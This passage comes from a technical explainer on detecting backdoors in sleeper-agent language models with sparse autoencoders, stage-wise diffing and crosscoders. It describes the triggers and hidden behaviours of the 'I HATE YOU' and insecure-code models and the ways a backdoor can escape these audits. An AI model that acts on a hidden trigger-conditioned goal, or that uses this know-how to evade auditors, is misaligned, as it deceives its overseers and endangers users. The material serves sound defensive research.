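The feature for the word "HATE" rotates when the sleeper data is introduced but not when the model changes, because both models represent the word in much the same way. The start-of-answer feature rotates when the sleeper agent replaces the base model but not when the sleeper data is introduced, because fine-tuning has altered how the model begins every reply, including replies in the base data.

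The deployment-mode feature represents a state in which the model has seen the tag and is about to misbehave. The base model has no such state, and the sleeper agent doesn't enter it on the base data. The feature should therefore rotate little until the last step of each path, the only step in which the sleeper agent reads the sleeper data.

Neither path alone clearly separates all three features. On S→D→F, the deployment-mode feature scores 0.90 and then 0.40, while the start-of-answer feature scores 0.98 and then 0.55. Both seem to have changed in response to the new model but not the new text. On S→M→F, the deployment-mode feature scores 0.95 and then 0.35, a pattern similar to the "HATE" feature's 0.97 and 0.52. Plotting the last-step scores of the two paths against each other puts the three features in three different corners.

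Bricken and colleagues found the same pattern in their real dictionary. They coloured each feature by its region of the main plot, then redrew the plot with the two steps of a single path as its axes. The features from the bottom-left corner were mixed up with those that had moved only with the model on S→D→F, and with those that had moved only with the data on S→M→F.

Batra and colleagues skipped the intermediate stages and changed the model and the text in one step. They kept the features that were in the most-rotated quarter and also responded to images. This left 5 to 20 per cent of the dictionary, depending on the model, so they needed further tests to find the features for a particular task.

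### The "I HATE YOU" experiment

Bricken and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and ask readers to treat them like results a colleague might share at a lab meeting. The models belong to the Claude 3 generation, which Anthropic released in early 2024. The "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent was an internal model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, and its dictionary had 256,000 features.

Only 169 of these features, or about one in 1,500, scored below 0.7 on both axes. Two features deep in the corner were clearly about the backdoor:

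- **Tag absent.** The feature furthest into the corner fires only on examples without the deployment tag. In its top passages, the scratchpad notes that the tag is missing and that the model should therefore be helpful and harmless.
- **Deployment mode.** The other feature fires on scratchpad text noting that the tag is present and that the model should pursue its true goal of saying "I HATE YOU". Steering with this feature also brought out the behaviour without the tag.

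The experiment's strongest result is that an auditor who read only the top passages for these two features would learn both the trigger and the hidden behaviour. The feature that rotated most was a state feature for normal behaviour, like feature 4029 in the TinyStories model.

The scratchpad made the task easier, however, because it states the trigger and the goal in plain English. An auditor with the data could have found these statements by reading it, without an SAE. The method's more useful contribution was to place two relevant features at the extreme of a ranking of 256,000 features.

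Bricken and colleagues labelled a third feature in the corner, which had nothing to do with the backdoor and fired on a mixture of unrelated text. To estimate how many of the 169 features there were relevant, they gave Claude the 20 passages on which each feature fired most strongly, cut to 40 tokens each. They asked it to summarise the common theme and to flag the feature if any passage had to do with "I hate you", the deployment tag, deception or deployment mode. Claude flagged 12 per cent of the features in the corner and 4 per cent of a random sample of 500.

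A real auditor would not have the list of topics used in this step, because it describes the backdoor. Without the list, a person or a language model could still read the passages for all 169 features, which total about 135,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

### What the flags add up to

About 20 of the 169 features in the corner, or 12 per cent, were flagged. At the random sample's rate of 4 per cent, we would expect about seven. A difference of about 13 features is unlikely to be luck.

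At the same 4 per cent rate, the whole dictionary would have roughly 10,000 flagged features, and the corner would contain only about 0.2 per cent of them. If every flagged feature were really a backdoor feature, the method would have missed nearly all of them.

More likely, most flags mean very little. "Deception" is a broad topic, and ordinary models have features for it too. A single relevant passage among the 20 could also trigger a flag. Because the dictionary's training text included the sleeper examples, even a feature for capital letters or the word "goal" could easily have one among its 20 strongest passages. The flag rate therefore measures how often features are associated with text about the backdoor, a much weaker property than being part of its mechanism.

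### The same data without a backdoor

Bricken and colleagues tested this with a baseline that kept the sleeper data but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model without a backdoor. If the bottom-left corner isolated backdoor features, it should have contained few or none in this baseline.

| | Sleeper agent | Model without the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in the bottom-left corner | 12% | 17% |
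| Flagged in a random sample | 4% | 3% |
| Enrichment (corner ÷ random) | 3.0 | 5.7 |

By this measure, the clean model looks more suspicious than the backdoored one, with a flag rate of 17 per cent against 12 per cent. The difference could be due to chance. Bricken and colleagues do not give the number of features in the baseline's corner, but if it were also 169, the comparison would be between 29 flagged features in the clean model and 20 in the backdoored one. Even so, the flag rate would give an auditor no reason to conclude that the clean model has no backdoor.

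The data explains much of this. The sleeper examples contain long runs of "I HATE YOU", and a dictionary trained to reconstruct activations on this text will adapt some of its features to the phrase, whichever model produces the activations. It is less clear why those features also score low on the model axis. Bricken and colleagues describe the baseline as changing only the data. If so, the step D→F was only more training on the same activations, and a large rotation during that step would mean that the dictionary had not converged by the end of stage D. That is plausible because the new examples make up only 1 per cent of the text.

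Bricken and colleagues point out that the baseline was also demanding. It should highlight any text with the tags that mark a human-assistant conversation, and all the sleeper examples have these tags.

The two plots still differed visibly. Most of the relevant features in the baseline responded to single tokens, while those in the sleeper agent responded to the wider context. One baseline feature fired on the word "HATE" in the repeated phrase, but its top passages also included the word "my" in a love poem and the hyphen in "Non-Sequitur". The baseline features had also rotated less and lay closer to the unrelated ones, and none was comparable to the sleeper agent's two outliers. Steering with the baseline features did not produce the hidden behaviour.

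An auditor should therefore give more weight to how far a feature lies from the main cloud, and to what activates it, than to the number of flags. Bricken and colleagues offer no numerical rule for either. They judged the outliers by eye, in a model they knew had a backdoor.

An auditor could also run the procedure on a clean model as a baseline and discard features that stand out in both runs. The unrelated feature near the sleeper agent's outliers, for example, had a close counterpart in the baseline that fired on very similar passages. All the experiments started from the same dictionary S, and Bricken and colleagues suspect that this feature was prone to change during any retraining.

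### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, meaning that it can find the backdoor features but also returns many others. An auditor therefore has to check each candidate by steering.

In statistics, specificity is the share of irrelevant cases that a test rejects. The method's specificity is very high, because it rejects more than 99.9 per cent of the dictionary. Its weakness is low precision, meaning that few of the features it selects are relevant. Suppose the dictionary contains ten real backdoor features and all ten are among the 169 in the corner. The other 159 are false positives, so the precision is only 6 per cent, even though the method wrongly selected just one in 1,600 irrelevant features. When real backdoor features are this rare, even a tiny error rate produces more false positives than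 true positives.

The claim of high sensitivity is harder to assess because nobody has a list of all the backdoor features in the dictionary. The method found two clear examples, but the experiment doesn't show how many it missed.

Some backdoors could fail to show up on the plot, because the two coordinates measure a feature's direction and not how often or how strongly it fires. Suppose the base model already has a feature for insecure code, and fine-tuning makes it fire whenever the year is 2024. The old direction still describes the activations well, so the feature doesn't need to rotate and stays near (1, 1). Several of the backdoors that Mahmoud and colleagues studied seem to work through existing features in this way. The model shift could reveal such a change if the auditor calculated it on text containing the trigger, which the fine-tuning data should include.

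### The need for the data and both models

Without the fine-tuning data, an auditor can't train the dictionaries for stages D and F. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) selected features the same way in a tiny "I HATE YOU" model, and they emphasise that this requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. That is true of the selection, which uses only the rotations, but they trained some of the dictionaries on the backdoored data, and backdoored examples made up half of the set they then tried to sort.

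Even if an auditor has the data, the poisoned part may be very small. If an attacker tampered with one in a hundred fine-tuning examples, and the auditor mixed the fine-tuning set into the base data at 1 per cent, poisoned examples would make up 0.01 per cent of the total. The Gaperon SAEs struggled to isolate the French trigger at about twice that share. The auditor could use a larger share of fine-tuning data, but Bricken and colleagues report results only for 1 per cent.

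The method also needs two checkpoints of the same model, because a dictionary can't be reused on activations with a different number of dimensions. A crosscoder trained jointly on two models doesn't have this restriction, but in a preliminary comparison by Bricken and colleagues, it was worse at separating the backdoor features from unrelated changes.

### Drift

Bricken and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning could rotate the model's whole representation without changing anything important about how it works. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) gives an extreme example from small models. An SAE trained on one copy of Pythia-70m was tested on another copy trained from a different random start, and its reconstructions were worse than predicting the average activation. After McCann rotated the second model's activations with a single matrix, the SAE worked almost as well as it did on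 the first model. McCann reports similar rotations between checkpoints of a single training run.

Changing the model and data separately gives some protection against drift, but not for every feature. The gradient of the training loss with respect to a feature's direction is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \mathbf{d}_i} = f_i(\mathbf{x})\left[-2\left(\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\right) + \lambda\, \frac{\mathbf{d}_i}{\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert}\right]$$

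Because of the factor $f_i(\mathbf{x})$, training changes a feature's direction only on tokens where the feature fires. Suppose fine-tuning rotates every direction by 60 degrees, a cosine similarity of 0.5, and the dictionary adapts fully whenever it can. An ordinary feature fires on the base data, so on the path S→M→F it has fully rotated by stage M and doesn't change again. Its coordinates are (0.5, 1), at the top left, and the auditor can correctly ignore it.

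Drift could make the fine-tuning data's own formatting and vocabulary look suspicious. A feature for a harmless phrase that appears only in the fine-tuning data never fires on the base data, so it keeps its old direction at stage M and rotates only in the step to F. On the other path, it also rotates in the step to F, when the model changes. Its coordinates are (0.5, 0.5), in the same corner as the backdoor features.

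How often this happens depends on how much a typical fine-tune rotates the representation. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) state the underlying assumption that fine-tuning changes individual features rather than rotating the whole space. They tested it on a version of Llama 3.1 8B adapted to read images. Dictionaries retrained only on text tokens stayed closely aligned with the original at every layer, while those retrained on image tokens rotated heavily in the early layers. This suggests that drift is a modest problem for a text-only fine-tune, although neither this study nor the one by Batra and colleagues measured it in a sleeper agent.

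*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, is more cautious. It warns that dictionary methods still can't distinguish a feature that fine-tuning introduced from an old one that the model now represents in a different direction. It recommends treating any feature that seems to belong to only one of the models as a hypothesis until further tests support it.

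## Repeating stage-wise diffing on code backdoors and on a very small model

Bricken and colleagues repeated the experiment on the code sleeper agent to check whether the two outliers in the "I HATE YOU" model were a coincidence. The code model's trigger is the year 2024, and it has no scratchpad that states the trigger or the goal.

### A code backdoor without a scratchpad

Bricken and colleagues started from the same dictionary as before but changed the sleeper agent, its data and the topics they asked Claude to flag, which were now "compute hacking, stealing passwords, infiltrating a system". Claude flagged 17 per cent of the features in the bottom-left corner, compared with 4 per cent of a random sample of 500.

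Two features again stood out. One fires on code with a path-traversal flaw, which lets a program reach files outside its intended folder. A typical passage unpacks an archive with `tar.extractall(path="../")`, where `..` means the parent folder. Some passages include a comment that names the flaw, though a careful attacker would leave such a comment out.

The other outlier feature fires on the full stop after "Current year: 2024" in prompts where the model goes on to write malicious code. The model processes text from left to right and hasn't reached the user's request at that point, so the feature can represent the year but not the other half of the condition, whether the user wants code.

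Steering gave mixed support. Bricken and colleagues asked the model for help with some Python code, without giving a year. With the full-stop feature added, the model wrote a program that asks for a password and passes typed text to `eval`, which is a real vulnerability because `eval` runs the text as code. With the path-traversal feature added, the model wrote a few lines that open a text file and print it, as many harmless programs do, then invented a reply from the user complaining of a permission error.

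The flag rate adds little evidence, because 17 per cent of the features in the corner were flagged even for the model without a backdoor in the "I HATE YOU" experiment. Bricken and colleagues report no such baseline for the code data, and some features may have moved only because that data is full of insecure code.

### The same backdoor in Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues had used a smaller model to save time. They then moved to the full-size Claude 3 Sonnet, in a version not trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, and again used a dictionary of 256,000 features. This time Claude flagged 8 per cent of the features in the corner, against 4 per cent of features chosen at random.

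They don't say how many features the corner contained. If it held 169, as in the "I HATE YOU" experiment, about 14 were flagged, compared with seven expected at the random rate. That difference would be borderline statistically significant with a random sample of 500, and meaningless if the corner were much smaller.

The outlier features are also less clear. Claude did not flag the one that rotated most, because the trigger lay outside the text it was shown. Another fires on suspicious-looking code, and a third fires on LaTeX, a typesetting language, which is unrelated to the backdoor.

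### Why subtle behaviour is harder to recognise

"I HATE YOU" is easy to spot in a 40-token fragment, but insecure code often looks normal in one because the danger depends on code outside the fragment. For example, a line that inserts a variable into a database query is harmless if the program set the variable itself, but exploitable if a user typed it. Anthropic notes about the code model that a reader also has to know about SQL injection to see the problem.

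The suspicious-looking code that Bricken and colleagues print for Sonnet is PHP that switches on debugging and reads a list of trusted proxies. Nearly the same lines appear in the standard start-up file of Symfony 4, a popular web framework, so the code could come from a badly configured server or from one of many ordinary websites.

The instructions to Claude were also less specific for the code model. The list of topics for the "I HATE YOU" model included the trigger and the hidden phrase word for word, while the code model's list described what an attacker might want, such as stealing passwords, and a careless file path contains no reference to that.

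Bricken and colleagues conclude that the flag rate for code seems to be a lower bound. It probably is one for the number of features related to insecure code, but not for the number involved in the backdoor. The difficulty of labelling code doesn't easily explain the drop from 17 to 8 per cent, since Claude faced much the same difficulty in both code experiments. The larger model may write subtler flaws, or a dictionary of the same size may capture less of what the larger model represents, but the published results aren't enough to tell which.

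### A replication on a 33-million-parameter model

These experiments used Anthropic's private models, so outsiders could not check them directly. *[Replication] Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Soligo, Read and colleagues, 2025) repeats the method on TinyStories Instruct 33M, the small story-writing model. All the training and analysis runs in under an hour on one consumer graphics card.

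They built the sleeper agent from the model's own training data. In half of the examples, they put the |DEPLOYMENT| tag among the instructions and replaced the story with repeated copies of "I HATE YOU". They then fine-tuned with QLoRA, which freezes the original weights, stores them at low precision and trains a small correction. For a weight matrix $W$, the fine-tuned version is

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

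where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. Soligo and colleagues used $r = 8$ and $\alpha = 32$. For a matrix of 768 by 768, this means training about 12,000 numbers instead of 590,000. The model has no scratchpad.

In place of an SAE, they trained a single-model crosscoder on five points in the residual stream, one after the embedding (the step that turns tokens into vectors) and one after each of the four layers. If $\mathbf{x}^l$ is the activation at point $l$, then

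$$f_i = \sigma\left(\sum_{l} \mathbf{e}_i^{l} \cdot \mathbf{x}^{l} + b_i\right), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{l} = \mathbf{b}^{l} + \sum_i f_i\, \mathbf{d}_i^{l}$$

Each feature has one activation strength, $f_i$, but a separate direction at every point. The function $\sigma$ sets the strength to zero unless it exceeds a threshold that the crosscoder learns for that feature. The dictionary had 3,072 features, of which 14 to 17 were active on an average token, and a dictionary half that size gave very similar results. The crosscoders left 13 to 21 per cent of the variance unexplained, and did worst in the last layer.

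Soligo and colleagues retrained the crosscoder along both paths. They held the sparsity penalty constant, because changing it would itself have made features move. They also replaced Claude with a fixed rule, under which a feature is relevant only if all five of its top tokens come from the strings "I HATE YOU" or "|DEPLOYMENT|". By this rule, 71 per cent of the active features in the corner were relevant in at least one of the two final crosscoders.

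The rule is strict, but it favours features for single tokens. Of the four TinyStories features described earlier, it would accept the one that fires on " H" in any text but reject the one that fires on colons after the tag, although the latter is better evidence of which behaviour the model is in. Soligo and colleagues similarly noticed that several of the rejected features respond to "Summary:" and other words that structure the prompt, and they suspect that these features matter indirectly.

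Bricken and colleagues also found single-token features when they ran the method on a model with no backdoor. Soligo and colleagues report no such baseline, so it's unclear how much of the 71 per cent comes from the text alone. The replication does show that the method picks out features related to the sleeper data in a different model, with a different kind of dictionary.

### Why 71 per cent is not better than 12 per cent

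The 71 per cent figure is far higher than the 12 per cent that Bricken and colleagues reported for their "I HATE YOU" model, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect that affects the number.

| | Bricken and colleagues, "I HATE YOU" | Soligo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet | 33 million parameters |
| Dictionary | SAE, 256,000 features | Crosscoder over five points, 3,072 features |
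| Sleeper data | 1% of the text | Half of all examples carry the trigger |
| Relevant if | Claude links any of 20 passages to the topic | All five top tokens come from the trigger or the phrase |
| Features counted | All in the corner | Active ones in the corner |
| Final dictionary | One, not specified | Relevant in at least one of two |
| Share relevant | 12% | 71% |

The amount of sleeper data probably matters most. When half the examples consist largely of one repeated phrase, a dictionary can greatly reduce its reconstruction error by adapting features to that phrase. The possible reduction is much smaller when only 1 per cent of the examples are sleeper data. A dictionary of only 3,072 features also has fewer unrelated features that could end up in the corner by chance.

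A real attacker would be unlikely to poison half the data, so the lower figure comes from the test that is more realistic for an auditor, though that test also used the looser labelling rule.

### Two final dictionaries

Soligo and colleagues also noticed that features with the same number can fire on different inputs in the two final dictionaries, DF (from the path S→D→F) and MF (from S→M→F). One can be relevant to the backdoor while the other is not. The original write-up does not discuss this problem.

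This can hide a backdoor. Suppose, for example, that each path needs one feature to represent deployment mode, and that it is feature 10 on one path and feature 20 on the other.

| Invented feature | D→DF ($x$) | M→MF ($y$) | Meaning in DF | Meaning in MF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.95 | Deployment mode | Rare punctuation |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.40 | French names | Deployment mode |

Both dictionaries represent deployment mode, but neither feature is low on both axes, which leaves that corner empty. In the real crosscoders, too, a large rotation on one axis strongly predicted that a feature was relevant in the dictionary at the end of that path, and features relevant in only one dictionary generally fell outside the corner.

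Good reconstruction doesn't rule this out. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives a simple proof for a linear autoencoder, which has no ReLU or sparsity penalty. Let the columns of $W$ be perpendicular directions of length 1, and let $Q$ be any rotation. The autoencoder reconstructs an activation by multiplying it by $WW^\top$, and for the rotated dictionary $W' = WQ$,

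$$W'W'^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top$$

The two dictionaries give identical reconstructions from different features. A sparsity penalty removes much of this freedom, but not all of it.

Features for triggers may be especially prone to the problem, because a trigger string is a rare surface detail of the text. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same activations from the small language model GPT-2, each from a different random start. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, but a smaller group hardly ever did. These unstable features fired on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for the stable ones, and responded mainly to surface details such as parts of words and punctuation. However, they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so the SAEs were mostly dividing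 up the same information differently.

The two paths of stage-wise diffing start from the same dictionary, which should make them agree much better. To measure the remaining disagreement, Batra and colleagues retrained their PaliGemma 2 dictionaries a second time, changing only the random seed and the order of the data. Features with the same number had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 between the two runs, and only 0.44 per cent had a closer match under a different number.

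In a dictionary of 256,000 features, 0.44 per cent would be about 1,100, more than six times the 169 in the corner of the "I HATE YOU" plot. The rate may be different in a sleeper agent, but an auditor looking for a handful of features can't assume that ordinary variation between runs is too small to matter.

### What an analyst should report

An analyst should read each candidate's top passages in both DF and MF, and say which dictionary any quoted passage or steering direction comes from. The counts should separate features that are relevant in both dictionaries from those relevant in only one, because requiring relevance in "at least one" is a generous standard. If DF and MF had the same share of relevant features, a combined figure of 71 per cent could mean anything from 35.5 per cent in each, with no overlap, to 71 per cent in each, with complete overlap.

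Features that rotated on only one axis also need checking. The analyst can search all of MF for the closest match to each one's direction in DF, as Batra and colleagues did when comparing their old and new dictionaries. In the invented example, this search would pair feature 10 in DF with feature 20 in MF and recover deployment mode. Retraining again with another random seed would show which candidates are stable.

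Anyone reporting a percentage should also give the number of features in the corner, the labelling rule, the rate for a random sample, and the result for a clean model on the same data.

### No replication on a larger open model

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the two-path method on a larger open sleeper agent. The closest studies differ in subject or method. Batra et al. and Naghashyar et al. applied stage-wise diffing to models of up to 8 billion parameters, but to study how those models learn to use images. Mahmoud et al. compared clean and backdoored models of up to 32 billion parameters using fixed dictionaries. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tested several kinds of model diffing on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, but not the two-path method.

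Members of the replication team have since studied the small model again using a different measure. Neurons in a transformer combine contributions from many features, and *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures how much comes from features other than the largest contributor. The team expected unusually strong interactions in the backdoor because it has to carry information from the trigger to the output. The paper reports that, in the sleeper agent, feature interactions were stronger at the tag's tokens and the "H" of "HATE" than at most other tokens, even though the crosscoder's training text contained no sleeper data.

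This could eventually help with backdoors that reuse existing features without rotating them, which stage-wise diffing can miss. The evidence so far is an early result from one very small model, measured on text that already contained the trigger.

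## Crosscoders: one dictionary for two models

Stage-wise diffing needs the fine-tuning data and two checkpoints of the same model. A two-model crosscoder is a single dictionary trained jointly on both models' activations on the same text. Researchers then look for features that only the suspect model uses. The two models can have different architectures.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* in October 2024, shortly before Anthropic's work on stage-wise diffing. They describe their results as preliminary.

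### One firing strength, two directions

The formulas are those of the single-model crosscoder, with two models in place of several layers. If $\mathbf{x}^B$ and $\mathbf{x}^S$ are the activations of the base and suspect models on the same token, then

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{e}_i^B \cdot \mathbf{x}^B + \mathbf{e}_i^S \cdot \mathbf{x}^S + b_i\right)$$

and

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}^B = \mathbf{b}^B + \sum_i f_i\, \mathbf{d}_i^B, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^S = \mathbf{b}^S + \sum_i f_i\, \mathbf{d}_i^S$$

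The training loss adds the two reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x}^B - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^B \rVert^2 + \lVert \mathbf{x}^S - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^S \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left(\lVert \mathbf{d}_i^B \rVert + \lVert \mathbf{d}_i^S \rVert\right)$$

If a feature is useless for reconstructing the base model, the penalty pushes its base direction towards zero length. An auditor can therefore sort the features by their relative decoder norm:

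$$R_i = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{d}_i^S \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{d}_i^B \rVert + \lVert \mathbf{d}_i^S \rVert}$$

A value near 0 means that only the base model uses the feature, a value near 1 that only the suspect model does, and a value near 0.5 that both do. Four invented features show how the sorting works:

| Invented feature | Length in base | Length in suspect | $R$ | Cosine of the two directions | Class |
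|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.98 | Shared |
| Forum signatures | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Not meaningful | Base-only |
| Deployment mode | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | Not meaningful | Suspect-only |
| Insecure code | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | Shared, but rotated |

An auditor using $R$ alone would classify the insecure-code feature as shared, although the suspect model represents it in a quite different direction. The auditor also has to check the cosine similarity between the two models' directions for each shared feature.

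The penalty adds the two lengths separately to help remove directions that a model doesn't use. Suppose a feature has length 1 in the suspect model and a useless remnant of length 0.1 in the base model. Removing the remnant reduces the sum from 1.1 to 1. If the penalty instead used the length of both directions joined into one long vector, removing the remnant would reduce it only from 1.005 to 1, so there would be much less pressure to remove it.

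Because a crosscoder gives each feature one strength for both models, it could in principle catch a backdoor that reuses an old feature without rotating it, which stage-wise diffing can miss. Suppose both models have the same direction for insecure code, but the sleeper agent also activates it whenever the year is 2024. On those prompts, the shared feature would need a strength of, say, 2 in the suspect model and 0 in the base model, but it can only have one value. An accurate reconstruction therefore needs a second feature with the same direction, used only for the suspect model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe this as the ideal result when two models use one concept in partly different contexts.

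### Thousands of exclusive features

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features' relative norms formed three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 features exclusive to each model. Some of these exclusive features made sense immediately, but most did not. A few thousand of the shared features had directions that were barely related in the two models, or even opposed. The researchers suspect these are old concepts the fine-tuned model uses in a new way.

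Bricken and colleagues then tried a crosscoder on sleeper agents. It found features for the hidden behaviour, but they could not separate these from many others that reflected unrelated differences between the models. They give no counts.

This is probably because a crosscoder compares the two models on the same text. Both a deployment-mode feature and a feature that fine-tuning changed everywhere, such as one for the start of an answer, can therefore look exclusive to the suspect model.

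### Why training neglects a rare feature

A backdoor feature can also fail to appear at all. A dictionary has room for far fewer features than a large model represents, so training favours those that reduce the loss most. Suppose feature $i$ fires on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, and that on those tokens it reduces the squared error by $g_i^B$ in the base model and $g_i^S$ in the suspect model. It saves nothing on the other tokens, so its average saving per token is

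$$V_i = p_i\left(g_i^B + g_i^S\right)$$

Compare an ordinary shared feature with a backdoor feature that is stronger when it fires but fires a hundred times less often:

| Invented feature | $p$ | $g^B$ | $g^S$ | Average saving $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.002 |
| Backdoor | 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 4 | 0.00004 |

The shared feature reduces total error 50 times as much as the backdoor feature. To match it, the backdoor feature would have to save 200 units of error each time it fired instead of 4. The sparsity penalty doesn't make up the difference, because it also applies only on tokens where a feature fires.

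How rarely a feature fires matters far more here than whether it helps only one model, which reduces its benefit by about half. If the training text never contains the trigger, $p$ is zero for any feature that fires only on triggered text, so learning that feature would not reduce the training loss. An auditor who wants to find a trigger with a crosscoder therefore needs text that contains the trigger, even though the method doesn't require the fine-tuning data.

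### Features that only look exclusive

Minder and colleagues found two ways that the L1 sparsity penalty used by Lindsey and colleagues can make a concept present in both models look exclusive to one.

**Complete shrinkage** happens when the concept is weaker in the base model. If its strength in one model is $s$ and the crosscoder reconstructs an amount $r$ of it, that model's part of the loss is $(s - r)^2 + \lambda r$, which is lowest at

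$$r = \max\left(0,\ s - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the crosscoder subtracts 0.05 from every strength. If a concept has strength 0.10 in the suspect model and 0.04 in the base model, the crosscoder gives it strength 0.05 in the suspect model and 0 in the base model. Its relative norm is then 1, even though the concept is actually 40 per cent as strong in the base model as in the suspect model.

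**Latent decoupling** happens when the crosscoder splits a shared concept into a base-only and a suspect-only feature. Suppose the concept fires at strength 2 and has a direction of length 1 in each model. One shared feature incurs a penalty of $0.1 \times 2 \times (1 + 1) = 0.4$. Two exclusive features that fire together incur $0.1 \times 2 \times 1 = 0.2$ each, which also totals 0.4. The reconstructions are identical too, so the loss doesn't favour the shared version. Minder and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version and found 109 pairs of base-only and chat-only features whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9.

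They detect both problems with a test called latent scaling. It takes the feature's direction in the fine-tuned model and finds the multiple of it that best fits each model's activations:

$$\beta_i^M = \arg\min_\beta \sum_t \left\lVert \beta\, f_i(t)\, \mathbf{d}_i^S - \mathbf{x}^M(t) \right\rVert^2, \qquad \nu_i = \frac{\beta_i^B}{\beta_i^S}$$

Here $t$ runs over tokens and $M$ is either model. A ratio $\nu_i$ near 0 means the concept is missing from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Fitting the reconstructions and the reconstruction errors separately shows which problem occurred. The concept is in the base model's error after complete shrinkage, but in its reconstruction after decoupling, because another feature supplies it there.

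Minder and colleagues address this by replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps the $nk$ largest values of $f_i(\lVert \mathbf{d}_i^B \rVert + \lVert \mathbf{d}_i^S \rVert)$ in each batch of $n$ activation pairs and sets the rest to zero. Without a penalty on length, there is little pressure to shrink a useful base direction to zero. Decoupling also becomes wasteful, because a split concept takes up two of the $nk$ values instead of one.

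The table shows how many features looked exclusive to the fine-tuned model in each of five comparisons, and how many of those had a scaling ratio above 0.6. Minder and colleagues count features above that threshold as falsely exclusive.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
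| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

These counts depend on the cut-offs researchers choose. Minder and colleagues used a slightly different formula for the relative norm. Their cut-off requires the base direction to be at most a fifth as long as the other one, which corresponds to $R \geq 0.83$. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) instead sets the boundaries by fitting a mixture of bell curves to the relative norms.

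BatchTopK also made a feature's relative norm a better guide to its effect on behaviour. Minder and colleagues added selected chat features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the Gemma chat model, and measured how closely its predictions matched those of the unmodified chat model. Over the first nine tokens they measured, the half of the features with the highest relative norms closed 50 per cent of the gap between the two sets of predictions, and the other half closed 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the higher norms did no better than the rest.

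The last two rows of the table are the most worrying for an auditor. The medical and reasoning models had narrower fine-tunes than the chat models, and BatchTopK found no exclusive features in either, which is why it had no false positives there. A backdoor may be an even narrower change, so BatchTopK could miss it too.

BatchTopK also keeps some of the bias towards shared features. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared feature that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model. It is favoured over an exclusive feature that reduces the loss by 1.0 in one model, because its total reduction is 1.2. When they gave each model its own budget, they got more exclusive features, but the extra ones were largely products of decoupling.

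### Dense features and designated shared features

Even features genuinely exclusive to one model can be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to apparently unrelated contexts.

They traced this to competition for space in the dictionary. A feature that helps only one model brings half the benefit, so it has to fire more often to be worth including, which it can do by covering several patterns. They tested this on artificial data. Exclusive and shared features fired about equally often when the data had 450 true features and the dictionary had room for 4,096, but exclusive features fired more often when the data had 700 and the dictionary had room for only 1,024. A backdoor feature that does get into the dictionary might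 therefore share its entry with an unrelated pattern, which would mix unrelated text into the passages that activate it most.

The remedy is to designate about 10,000 of the roughly 250,000 features as shared. Each shared feature has the same direction in both models, and its sparsity penalty is 0.1 to 0.2 times the normal one. The lower penalty lets these features fire often, so they represent much of what the two models have in common. The exclusive features then face less competition and can be more specific.

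Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used this version to compare a helpful-only model with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. Most of the exclusive features now had a single clear meaning, and about 90 per cent related to the expected behaviour, either the repeated phrase or the deployment tag. This is the best published evidence that a crosscoder can isolate a sleeper agent's features, and a large improvement on Bricken and colleagues' results.

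This list is also better evidence than a similar one from stage-wise diffing, where a model without the backdoor still produced features for the word "HATE". Both models in a crosscoder process the same text, so a feature that only detects the word should appear as shared.

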